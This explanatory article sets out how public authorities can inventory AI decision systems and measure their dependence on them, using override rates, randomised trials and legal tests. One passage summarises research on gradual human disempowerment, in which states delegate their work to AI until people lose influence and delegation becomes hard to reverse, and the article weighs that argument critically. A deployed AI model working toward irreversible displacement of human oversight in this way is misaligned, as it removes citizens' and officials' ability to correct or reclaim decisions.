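# How Public Bodies Measure Their Dependence on AI Decision Systems

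## What it means for an authority to depend on an AI decision system

Public authorities decide who receives a benefit, who may enter the country, and whether a suspect faces a charge. Many of these decisions now involve software. Some programs make the decision automatically, while others produce a score or recommendation for an official, who then signs the decision. After some years, an authority may no longer be able to manage without the program, or its staff may have stopped noticing when the program is wrong. The ordinary management figures may not show either change.

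An authority depends on an AI decision system to the extent that it could not decide properly and on time, and correct its own errors, if the system were absent or wrong. This dependence can be worthwhile, but an authority that has never measured it cannot judge whether it is.

### Which systems count

An AI decision system is software, built with any technique, that makes an official decision about a person or case, or supplies a score, ranking, draft or recommendation for one. The Canadian federal government's rules for its own departments have nearly the same scope. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that assists or replaces an officer's judgment in a decision affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests, whether the system uses machine learning or hand-written rules.

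The definition therefore covers a program that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial, a fraud score, and a chatbot that officers ask for a course of action. It excludes spam filters. It also excludes a program that turns away applicants under 18 when the regulation itself sets that age, because the rule leaves no judgment for the program to replace. A pilot counts as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

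In Canada it makes no difference whether an officer takes the final decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that it does make a difference among several flawed assumptions. By the time a recommendation reaches the official, the software has determined which data matter and what follows from them. If the official then accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic, even if the official signs the decision. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

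### Use, reliance and dependence

An authority uses an AI decision system when the system is running and its outputs reach the people who decide. Use alone reveals little about the system's effect, because people can use a system without relying on it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

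Reliance means that officials act on a system's output in particular cases. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to an EDPS briefing they frequently followed the tool. The briefing gives no figure. Relying on a tool becomes a problem when its output is wrong. In a 2023 study described in the same briefing, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was incorrect, regardless of their experience. In their 1997 classification of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call this kind of overreliance "misuse" and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

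Dependence is a condition of the authority as a whole, and it can grow while use and reliance stay the same. Bainbridge worried about automated plants monitored by people who had once run the process by hand. The plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later generations would not have. When the last of these operators retires, the plant uses its automation as before, but nobody is left who could take over. She also knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management stayed to stop them, so that plant could evidently run without its automation.

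Switching a system off does not end an authority's dependence on it. *AI Debris* (2026), a study of what failed AI systems leave behind, gives reasons to doubt that an organisation's old abilities will return, though organisations often expect them to. Skilled staff may be scarce, unwritten knowledge may have disappeared, and people may have lost confidence in their own judgment. The study treats this loss as a harm that outlasts the system.

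### Three questions

The definition of dependence covers two problems: the system may be absent, or it may be wrong. Assessing the first means finding out whether the authority could make the decisions without the system. For the second, it means finding out whether officials really examine the outputs before a decision goes out and, because some errors will get past any official, whether the people affected can get a wrong result changed.

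A hypothetical benefits office illustrates what answering these questions involves. Its AI system reads each claim and recommends approval or refusal, and a caseworker then decides.

| The invented benefits office | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Claims | 10,000 a month |
| Caseworkers | 20 |
| Working hours per caseworker | 130 a month |
| Time per claim with the system | 15 minutes |
| Time per claim without the system | 60 minutes |
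| Recommendations that caseworkers override | 3% |
| Refusals | 24,000 a year |

The caseworkers have 2,600 hours a month between them, and processing claims with the system takes 2,500, so the office keeps up. Each month they override about 300 of the system's recommendations and refuse 2,000 claims, one in five.

Little can be concluded from these figures, though a manager might find them reassuring. The 60-minute figure may date from before the system was introduced, when staff were in practice. Careful caseworkers using a good system could produce a 3% override rate, but so could inattentive ones using a mediocre system. The total of 24,000 refusals doesn't show how many were wrong, or how many of the people wrongly refused ever got their money.

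### Why one answer cannot stand in for another

An authority can have an alternative to a system and still lack effective oversight of it. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school exam grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator could have based grades on those predictions instead, whatever their faults. The EDPS recounts that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and that the Royal Statistical Society's offer to help review it met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

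The reverse can happen in the invented office. Even if its caseworkers caught every wrong recommendation, the month's claims would still take 10,000 hours without the system. The staff would have only 2,600 hours, leaving them 7,400 short.

Appeals cannot make up for weak checking either. They reach only the decisions that somebody contests, and a claimant whom the office wrongly approves has little reason to complain, so those mistakes stand unless a caseworker stops them. Appeals can reveal errors that even the most attentive caseworker would miss because the decisive fact is not in the file and only the claimant knows it. But an appeal will not help much if the person hearing it starts from the same AI recommendation and treats it as settled.

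So an authority needs separate evidence on each question, even though the answers can influence one another. Bainbridge's central argument is about one such connection. Automation typically leaves people to monitor the machine and to take over when it fails. Both tasks require knowledge that people gain by doing the work and keep only by continuing to do it. Taking over may require even more skill than the old manual job did, because something has already gone wrong by then. Monitoring is awkward because the operator is expected to judge whether the machine is right, even though the organisation installed it because it outperformed the operator.

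Her evidence comes from industrial process control and the flight deck, and parts of it apply poorly to office work. A caseworker does not monitor instruments through long uneventful periods and has no manual dexterity to lose. But her point about knowledge does apply. Someone who has spent three years confirming recommendations has had little practice in working out entitlement from the case file alone. Without that practice, caseworkers can become worse both at spotting bad recommendations and at deciding claims without the system.

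### Where the questions come from

Concern with correction comes from administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on a tradition that bases official power on giving reasons, letting people take part, and allowing review. These practices support one another, since a reviewer can do little with a decision that came without reasons. The paper turns the tradition into a practical test of whether a person affected by an AI-backed decision can see how to challenge it, have it reconsidered promptly and impartially, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. This test is more demanding than checking whether an appeal procedure exists.

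The question about checking grew out of the research on operators and automation to which Bainbridge, Parasuraman and Riley contributed. The question about replacement belongs to business continuity planning, in which an organisation works out in advance how to keep its services running when something they depend on fails. Planners who have asked how services would continue after a flood or power cut can ask the same about the failure of a recommendation system. However, continuity plans usually start from an outage, so a system that runs smoothly while producing wrong answers may not trigger any plan.

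Canada addresses all three concerns in one instrument. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to tell clients how they can challenge a decision. For higher-impact decisions, it also requires that a human make the final decision and that the department have a continuity plan in case the system is unavailable. Departments must monitor outcomes and publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are. However, the directive contains no measure of dependence, and a department could satisfy the continuity clause with an untested plan.

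Being able to carry out such a plan matters more than having one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, and still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They ask whether delegation remains reversible in practice. For a benefits office, that depends on staff, hours and skill.

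The most ambitious reason for measuring dependence concerns whole states. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over government step by step, without a coup and without any machine seeking power. Elections help keep states roughly in line with their citizens' interests today, but the state's need for its people may matter more. A state needs their taxes, labour and willing compliance, and it acts through officials who interpret the rules and police who can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less and can become more independent of them, and the paper treats such states as a partial preview of how people could lose influence.

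AI could remove the need for people to do the work of government. Each step would be reasonable on its own, since software can work without rest, apply policy more consistently and cost less than staff in the long run. After enough steps, elections might still take place and ministers might still sign decisions, but those decisions might be made by systems too complex for people to examine without more AI. The same concern applies within a single authority, where an official's discretion restrains the state only if the official uses it, and the authority can take back a task only if somebody still knows how to do it.

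This forecast applies only if AI can replace people across most of what a state does. It rests on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparison, with no measurements of actual authorities. A benefits office that cannot cope without its software is weak evidence about the fate of democracy. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules and take the authority back, and that permanent disempowerment would require losing those means too. The argument does justify attention to the trend, because a series of reasonable delegations can add up to something that no one chose.

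### The absence of a standard measure

Kulveit and colleagues want this kind of change detected and quantified, but they acknowledge that this is difficult because many social systems have no outside reference point to measure against. The political indicators they suggest, such as the complexity of legislation and AI's role in forming policy, are too coarse for a single office. The researchers also leave open how to tell AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

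In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, an April 2026 report from the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) wrote that "no widely accepted metrics exist" for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They proposed some metrics based on the mathematics of group decisions, and advised organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. In a RAND interview that June, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux said that he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits". These would examine how each new AI model might affect human decision-making, not the condition of one authority after years of using one system.

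The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, is the closest thing to a ready-made instrument. Its items touch on all three questions and include override and error-detection rates, periodic tests of staff working without the system, and accessible appeals. But an institution can complete every item without learning what override rate should concern it or how much of its work could continue during an outage, and the EDPS warns that the checklist is not a formal compliance tool. *Beyond accuracy* (November 2026), a study of assurance for AI in public services, concluded that public bodies still needed guidance on which checks to choose, the ability to carry them out, and clear responsibility for justifying their reliance on the results.

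An authority that wants to know how dependent it is must therefore assemble the measurement itself, and would do well to keep the parts separate. Sienicki and Sienicki prefer separate measures to a single score because oversight, people's ability to contest decisions and the capacity to recover can move in different directions. The invented office could speed up its appeals in the same year that its last caseworker with experience of deciding cases unaided retires, and a single index might show no change.

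## Listing the systems and recording what each one decides

An authority that wants to measure its dependence needs a list of the decisions in which software plays a part. Without the list, it cannot work out what share of its decisions involve a system, and it will not plan for the loss of a system that nobody has recorded. A register of software licences is not enough, because it does not show what staff use the software for.

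### Why each entry is a type of decision

Each entry in the inventory should be a type of decision, such as whether to pay a sickness benefit, with the software recorded inside it. The number of cases, the official who signs and the route of appeal all belong to the decision, not the product, and the same product can have very different effects in two places. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, describe two chatbots for case handlers. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would apply to the chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility but not to the one that supplies facts such as the applicant's age, though a single assistant could do both.

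Several products can also contribute to one decision. One program might summarise the medical evidence, another look up earlier claims and a third rank files by urgency. Each looks minor in a list of products. Under the draft guidelines, they count as one system if their joint outputs materially influence the decision about a person, even if each would be exempt by itself.

The authority's legal powers and standard letters are a better starting point than its contracts, since every letter that grants, refuses, reduces or reclaims something marks a decision. Starting with contracts is quickest, but it finds only what somebody bought under the name of AI. The person compiling the inventory then sits with staff and follows a few real cases of each type from arrival to letter, noting each point at which software supplies a fact, a score or a piece of text, or sets the order of work. Some of these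 points come well before anything that staff would call a decision. That person then checks contracts, IT records and data protection assessments for anything missed.

### What each entry records

Every later estimate is a share of the yearly volume, so the authority should count decisions, not log-ins or queries, and count refusals separately. It should record the job title of whoever signs the decision, and whether that person sees the system's output before forming a view of the case. The "supplier" entry should include contractors who prepare or make decisions on the authority's behalf, because their software is easy to overlook. The logging entry should show whether the authority keeps both the system's output and the final decision for the same case, because without both, nobody can later calculate even an override rate.

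Recording the system's role takes more thought because the categories can be hard to tell apart. Six verbs cover most of what these systems do: gather, sort, score, recommend, draft and decide. A program that files visa documents into fixed folders only gathers, but the European Commission considers that one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" has begun to make value judgements. The entry should describe what the system does in practice, even if the supplier describes it differently.

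Recording the kind of software is also useful. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort systems into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic types, according to what they allow officials and citizens to do. They point out that a system whose role is to "suggest" might produce one risk score or several paragraphs of text, which differ in how far anyone can explain or contest them.

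In the invented benefits office, suppose that there is a fraud model as well as the system that recommends approval or refusal. The office bought the model in 2023. It scores each new claim, and a high score automatically puts the claim on hold while an investigator asks for more documents. A caseworker then decides the claim in the usual way. A product list would have one line for each program, but the inventory has these two entries:

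| Field (invented office) | Should the office pay this claim? | Should this claim wait for a fraud check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly volume | 120,000 decisions, including 24,000 refusals | 120,000 claims scored |
| System's role | Recommends | Scores, and decides on the hold |
| Who signs | A caseworker | Nobody |
| Supplier | Outside company | A different outside company |
| What the office logs | Recommendation and final decision | Score only |
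| Route of appeal | Appeal against a refusal | None until the claim is decided |

The office probably would not have recorded the right-hand column if it had asked its managers which decisions AI makes. Nobody signs the hold or can appeal against it, although a claimant may go without money while it lasts.

### When the law treats a system as deciding

An authority could use a legal definition to decide which systems to list. At least five such definitions exist, and they differ partly because each triggers different duties.

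The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payments, which banks use when deciding on loans. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. As the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2023) explained, this rested on the German court's description of the facts, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The legal status of a score therefore depends on what its recipients do with it, which an authority can count. However, the case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so applying it to a score that an authority calculates for its own staff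 requires an argument by analogy.

The AI Act first looks at a system's purpose, as intended by its supplier. Systems for assessing eligibility for essential public benefits are high-risk unless they perform only a limited task, such as indexing documents, and do not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission interprets the second condition to mean that the system does not affect the substance of the decision. A system that makes a specific recommendation on a case does not qualify for the exemption, and adding a human reviewer is not enough alone to exempt a system. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, for instance by predicting their reliability or behaviour.

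The weakness of this approach is that the supplier makes the assessment before anyone knows how officials will behave. The draft guidelines exempt a tool that summarises medical reports, on the understanding that the case handler must review the relevant information in the original reports. If busy handlers read only the summary, an exempt tool could shape every decision.

In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. The definition, reproduced in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, covers AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's access to government services. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so AI can meet the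 definition without being the only influence, but a system that supplies one small factor among many would not.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, a critical article from early 2025 when the Act was still a bill, warned that people without the time, training or understanding to contribute could approve decisions superficially, and that the safeguards for solely automated decisions would then not apply. Its example was a tool that the Department for Work and Pensions uses for a sickness benefit. The tool suggests a matching profile and an agent then reviews the case, but the department's own risk assessment acknowledged that agents might simply accept the suggestion. An appeal court in Amsterdam considered a similar arrangement at Uber, whose employees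 took part in decisions to dismiss drivers. The court found no meaningful human input, partly because those employees did not necessarily know enough to change the result.

Canada's directive has the lowest threshold of the five because it also covers partial automation. The Government of Canada takes this to include any score, summary or other information that a system generates and presents to an officer during the decision, so the directive covers the medical summary that the EU guidelines would exempt. But it applies to about 97 federal institutions, not including the Canada Revenue Agency, and only to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020 or has significantly modified since.

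The EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply to any of these systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes benefits systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. A system already in service when the rules start to apply must comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by then. An EU benefits office could therefore use an existing system until the summer of 2030 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. The GDPR, as the court interpreted it in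 the SCHUFA case, already applies to that office.

### One fraud flag under five tests

The invented office's fraud model is a borderline case because it never refuses anyone. The table shows how each test would come out if that law governed the office.

| Test | Does it cover the fraud model? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, SCHUFA ruling | Possibly | It would if caseworkers refused nearly all flagged claims. The office does not log this. |
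| EU, AI Act | Yes, from the dates above | The European Commission lists fraud flagging as high-risk because it exposes applicants to scrutiny, delay or refusal. |
| US, principal basis | Yes for the hold, doubtful for the refusal | The score alone causes the hold. A refusal may rest on what the investigator finds. |
| UK, meaningful human involvement | Yes for the hold if its effect is significant, probably not for the refusal | No human takes part in the hold. A caseworker decides the claim, and may or may not do so with care. |
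| Canada, partial automation | Yes | The Government of Canada counts both fraud estimates and decisions to launch an investigation. |

Listing the hold as a separate entry changes the American and British answers. If the office listed only its final decisions, it could truthfully report that a caseworker makes every one, but leaving out the hold would be a serious omission. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, as Computer Weekly recounts, a self-learning algorithm disproportionately flagged low-income and ethnic minority families as fraud risks. Wrongful investigations and repayment demands then pushed thousands of people into poverty.

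To measure its dependence, an authority should use a threshold as low as Canada's, without the cut-off date, and record separately which legal tests each entry meets. The narrower SCHUFA and British tests make poor entry conditions because they depend on how officials treat the output, which the authority cannot know until it has measured it. A low threshold produces a longer list with many entries that turn out not to matter, but the authority can give those entries less attention once it knows their volumes and roles.

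### What public registers contain

Several governments publish lists of their systems. An authority can use these lists to find out what similar bodies run, but the lists are incomplete, and what counts as one entry varies.

The Netherlands opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022. Public bodies can list simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI, and entries describe a system's purpose, legal basis and human involvement. Public bodies had no general legal duty to register their systems when it opened, so one without an entry could still have been using them.

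In the UK, central government departments must publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The template includes questions about the scale of use, human review and appeals, which is close to what measurement needs. Few departments had filled it in by early 2025, when Computer Weekly found 47 records, more than half of them published since the start of that year. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026) gives a total of over 1,500 public AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion. The difference is large enough that an authority should compare its own contracts with its published records. It is not a count of missing systems, because the two figures are more than a year apart and many contracts will have nothing to do with decisions about people.

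US federal agencies list AI "use cases", which are closer to types of decision than products are. The 2024 inventories contained more than 1,700, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reported that the 2025 memorandum kept the Biden administration's expanded inventories. The inventories do not cover state governments, which decide most claims for unemployment insurance and food assistance. Canada's federal AI register opened in November 2025 with about 400 systems, and its entries describe what each system is for and who built it.

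None of the four routinely shows how many decisions a system affects in a year and how often officials depart from its output, so readers can learn that a system exists but not how much would change without it.

Even a government's internal count can be hard to interpret. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a review by French government inspectors, reports that the state's digital directorate had identified more than 140 AI products. The number of projects per ministry ranged from 0 to 74. A zero might mean that a ministry has no AI or that it keeps poor records. The inspectors proposed that every administration maintain a map of its AI projects, mainly to share services and avoid duplication. Such a map would help with an inventory, but it would list projects rather than decisions.

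### How systems go missing

Suppliers add AI features to software that an authority already owns, sometimes in a routine update, so there is no new purchase to alert anyone. The US memorandum excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors, from its definition of an AI system. This exclusion is sensible for spelling correction, but less so when a caseworker uses the word processor to draft the reasons for a refusal. In the EU, this kind of use can have legal consequences for the authority. The European Commission warns in its draft that an organisation may take on the supplier's duties if it repurposes a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

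Staff also use tools that nobody has approved. Cunéo and colleagues write that up to 40% of French public officials could be doing this, but the figure comes from a September 2025 study of local authority staff by an association of senior local government managers, so it may not hold for ministries or other countries. At that rate, 8 of the 20 caseworkers in the invented office would be using such tools. Those 8 handle 4,000 claims a month between them, and the office would have no record of which of those claims involved the tools. Staff will probably answer more honestly in an anonymous survey about tasks, such as summarising a claimant's letters, than if they are told to declare their software. The French inspectors propose giving all officials secure tools, which an authority could also set up to keep logs.

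Old scoring rules also get left off the list, because nobody thinks of them as AI. Suppose the invented office's fraud model were instead a points formula that its staff had written in 2012. The AI Act might not apply, since the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets the Act's definition of AI. Canada's directive would exempt the formula because of its date until somebody significantly modified it. Yet the formula could put the same claims on hold. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that written rules can be too complex for a person to follow when thousands of them interact, and that a neutral-looking rule can discriminate when applied to real data. They give the example of a rule that declines benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may disadvantage women who have taken maternity leave.

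An inventory also goes out of date. The Government of Canada lists changes that bring an older system within its directive, and an authority can use the same list to decide when to revise an entry. The list includes an upgrade to what the system can analyse, a change in the population it affects and use of the system for another service. Security patches and ordinary maintenance do not count.

An authority can test whether its list is complete by checking finished cases. The invented office might draw 60 decided claims at random and identify every program that contributed to each. If all the programs are on the list, the office can be about 95% confident that unlisted software contributes to fewer than 5% of its claims, because at a rate of 5% the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or roughly 4.6%. Unlisted software could still contribute to up to 6,000 claims a year.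 Finding none in a sample of 300 would lower the limit to about 1%, or 1,200 claims. The calculation assumes that software leaves a trace in the case file, as a fraud score usually does. The check would therefore miss a chatbot on a caseworker's own phone, which the office would learn about only from the caseworker.

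## Estimating how many decisions the system changes

Once an authority has listed its systems, it can estimate each one's influence, meaning the share of decisions that come out differently because the authority used the system. To do this, it must find out what officials would have decided without the system, which ordinary case records do not contain.

### Why agreement does not show influence

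The invented benefits office has a 3% override rate, so its final decisions match the system's recommendation on 97% of claims. The office might have made many of the same decisions without the system.

Suppose the office asks its caseworkers to decide 1,000 claims alone and record their view before they open the recommendation. Their first view matches it in 850 claims and differs in 150. They then switch to the system's answer in 120 of those 150 and keep their own in 30. Final agreement is 970 claims, the familiar 97%. The switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which officials adopt the system's answer, is 120 out of 150, or 80%. The system changed 120 decisions out of 1,000, so its influence is 12%. Two other offices could report the same agreement with very different influence:

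| Per 1,000 claims (all invented) | Agree at first | Switch to the system | Final agreement | Switch rate | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The benefits office | 850 | 120 of 150 | 97% | 80% | 12% |
| An office whose staff think like the system | 970 | 0 of 30 | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| An office whose staff often disagree but give way | 500 | 470 of 500 | 97% | 94% | 47% |

Over a year, 12% of the benefits office's claims is 14,400 decisions. With a sample of 1,000, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the true number is probably between 12,000 and 17,000.

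The switch rate is worth reporting separately because influence can change while the switch rate stays the same. If caseworkers and the system initially agreed on 950 of 1,000 claims, an 80% switch rate would produce only 4% influence. If a faulty update made them disagree on 400, the same switch rate would produce 32% influence, and many of the changed decisions would be mistakes. An office with low influence and a high switch rate is therefore more exposed to a bad update than its influence figure suggests.

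### Recording a view first

This method follows each claim through both stages, so the office learns which decisions changed, in which direction, and who changed them. Every claimant also still gets the benefit of the system's input. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists the method among the standard trial designs as "one-group pretest-posttest".

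The method's weakness is that writing down an answer first may change what people do next. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If the habit works, it reduces the influence that the office is trying to measure, and the true figure in ordinary work, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start, would be above 12%. The 12% figure could also be too high, because a caseworker who knows that an answer is one click away may put little effort into the first view and then abandon it easily.

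Caseworkers also change their minds on a second reading. The office can check for this by asking them to reconsider a random sample of claims without showing them anything new. If they revise 2% of those claims, the office should not attribute all 12 points to the system.

The other drawback is that an unaided view takes 60 minutes instead of 15. The office has only 100 spare hours a month, enough to cover the extra 45 minutes on about 133 test claims, so a sample of 1,000 would take nearly eight months.

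### Withholding the output at random

An authority gets the most trustworthy comparison by withholding the system's output from officials in randomly chosen cases. If decisions in those cases differ from decisions in the rest by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the system. The authority still has to calculate the outputs it withholds, or it cannot tell how often officials would have agreed with the system anyway.

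Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first field trial of this kind with a judge and a risk score. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime while awaiting trial. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return that requires no deposit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The judge always had the police affidavit and whatever the lawyers added, and could ignore the score.

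The first year produced 1,891 cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations. The two matched in 69.9% of cases when the judge could not see the score and in 75.5% when the judge could, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). An auditor with only the second figure could not have known that most of this agreement would have occurred even if the judge had not seen the score.

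The totals were even less informative. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the score and 948 with it, because two shifts cancelled each other out. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the score and 52% with it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge granted one in 85% of cases without the score and 89% with it.

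The 5.6 points equal the score's influence only if the score never moved the judge away from its recommendation. Call *a* the share of cases in which seeing the score moves the judge towards the recommendation, and *b* the share in which it moves the judge away, perhaps because the score looks absurd. The trial estimates *a* − *b*, while influence is *a* + *b*. No case appears in both groups, so the trial cannot estimate *a* and *b* separately. Taken at face value, the agreement rates allow any influence from 5.6% to 54.6%. To reach the upper end, the judge would have to switch to the recommendation in every case where the unaided decision differed from it, and switch away in about a third of the cases where they matched. That is hard to believe, so the 5.6% is more useful, as a minimum. The invented office could narrow the range by recording first views in a separate random set of claims,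 since that method counts movements in each direction.

The final results cover the whole assignment period, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found modest changes overall but larger ones for some people. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Low cash bail accounted for most of the difference. The changed decisions led to no measurable change in new crime or missed hearings, but whether decisions improve is a separate question from how many change.

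A newer trial, in four Utah counties, allows a comparison. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 cases in which judges decided from files alone, with no hearing. In 52.7% of cases without the score, judges set cash bail although the formula favoured release. With the score the share was 46.1%. Judges also released people against the recommendation in about 5% of cases in each group. The agreement rates follow by subtraction:

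| Agreement between judge and recommendation | Score withheld | Score shown | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dane County, first year | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% | 6.0 points |

Utah's judges disagreed with the recommendation more than half the time, and Dane County's judge agreed with it about three-quarters of the time. But the score changed the rate of agreement by nearly the same amount in both places. Ranking the two courts by agreement would have misrepresented where the score mattered more.

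A small authority will get less precise estimates. If the invented office withheld the recommendation from 133 claims in one month and found 85% agreement, against 97% elsewhere, its estimate of influence would range from about 6% to 18%. The estimate also depends on how the office sets up the test. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how experimental design choices change the measured effect on decisions.

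### Influence without more agreement

A system can change decisions without making officials follow it more often. The best evidence comes from child protection in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected households, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave these teams a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care within two years. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

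The score changed which children were investigated, even though the total number of investigations did not change and workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Workers with the score investigated more of the children whose hospital records later pointed to harm, and fewer of the healthier ones. Notes from the team discussions suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, freed workers to think about what the current report added to that history. In the notation above, *a* and *b* can both be large while their difference is close to zero.

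An authority should therefore compare *which* people receive each decision, as well as how many do. In the invented office, if 60 of the 120 switches went from approval to refusal and 60 from refusal to approval, the refusal rate would be 20% with or without the system. The manager would see no effect, although 60 people in every 1,000 had lost a benefit because of a recommendation.

The Colorado trial also shows why the unit of randomisation matters. Grimon and Mills randomised by household, and a family reported again stayed in its original group. They contrast this with a trial elsewhere that randomised by team and day. In that trial, families with repeated reports were likely to meet a team with the score eventually, which made the groups harder to compare. A benefits office could do the equivalent of the Colorado design by keeping each claimant in the same group through renewals and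 repeat claims.

Workers recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access, which is weaker than the effect of reading the score every time. Access is the right comparison for measuring dependence, because an authority loses access when a system goes down.

### Staggered introduction and similar offices

If an authority has not yet introduced a system everywhere, it can let offices start at different dates in random order. In any given month, it can then compare the offices that have the system with those still waiting. This "stepped-wedge" design suits systems that reorganise the whole workflow, where hiding the output from individual cases would be impractical, and no office has to give up something it already uses. But the opportunity comes only once unless a major upgrade creates another, and a handful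 of offices gives weak evidence. New training usually arrives with the software, so the comparison measures their combined effect. If the waiting offices calculate the recommendations without showing them to staff, the authority can compare how often decisions match the recommendations, as well as decision totals.

Public bodies can compare similar offices, or similar groups of cases, without running an experiment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists several such comparisons used outside the laboratory, including comparisons before and after a system is introduced and matching of similar cases. In *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes*, Lowder and colleagues (2021) matched 2,631 defendants who received a risk assessment during a pilot year to two groups who did not. But defendants or offices that look alike in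 the records may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

In a large county in the western United States, a technical fault kept child protection teams from displaying a risk score in afternoon meetings, though they could display it in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Once the score was in place, morning teams sent 48% of reports for investigation and afternoon teams 37%. This 11-point gap is a misleading measure of the score's effect because different reports arrive at different times of day. After adjusting for the type of report, the supervisor and the date, the researchers estimated that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports and had little effect on high-risk ones. They could not check whether the gap existed before the score was introduced,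 because unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating mornings from afternoons in that period.

They also compared cases just above and below the points where the display changed colour, since these cases are otherwise nearly identical. Most colour changes made no difference, but moving from orange to red raised the rate of investigation. An authority can run this analysis on existing records wherever a score crosses a threshold, but the results apply only to cases near the threshold.

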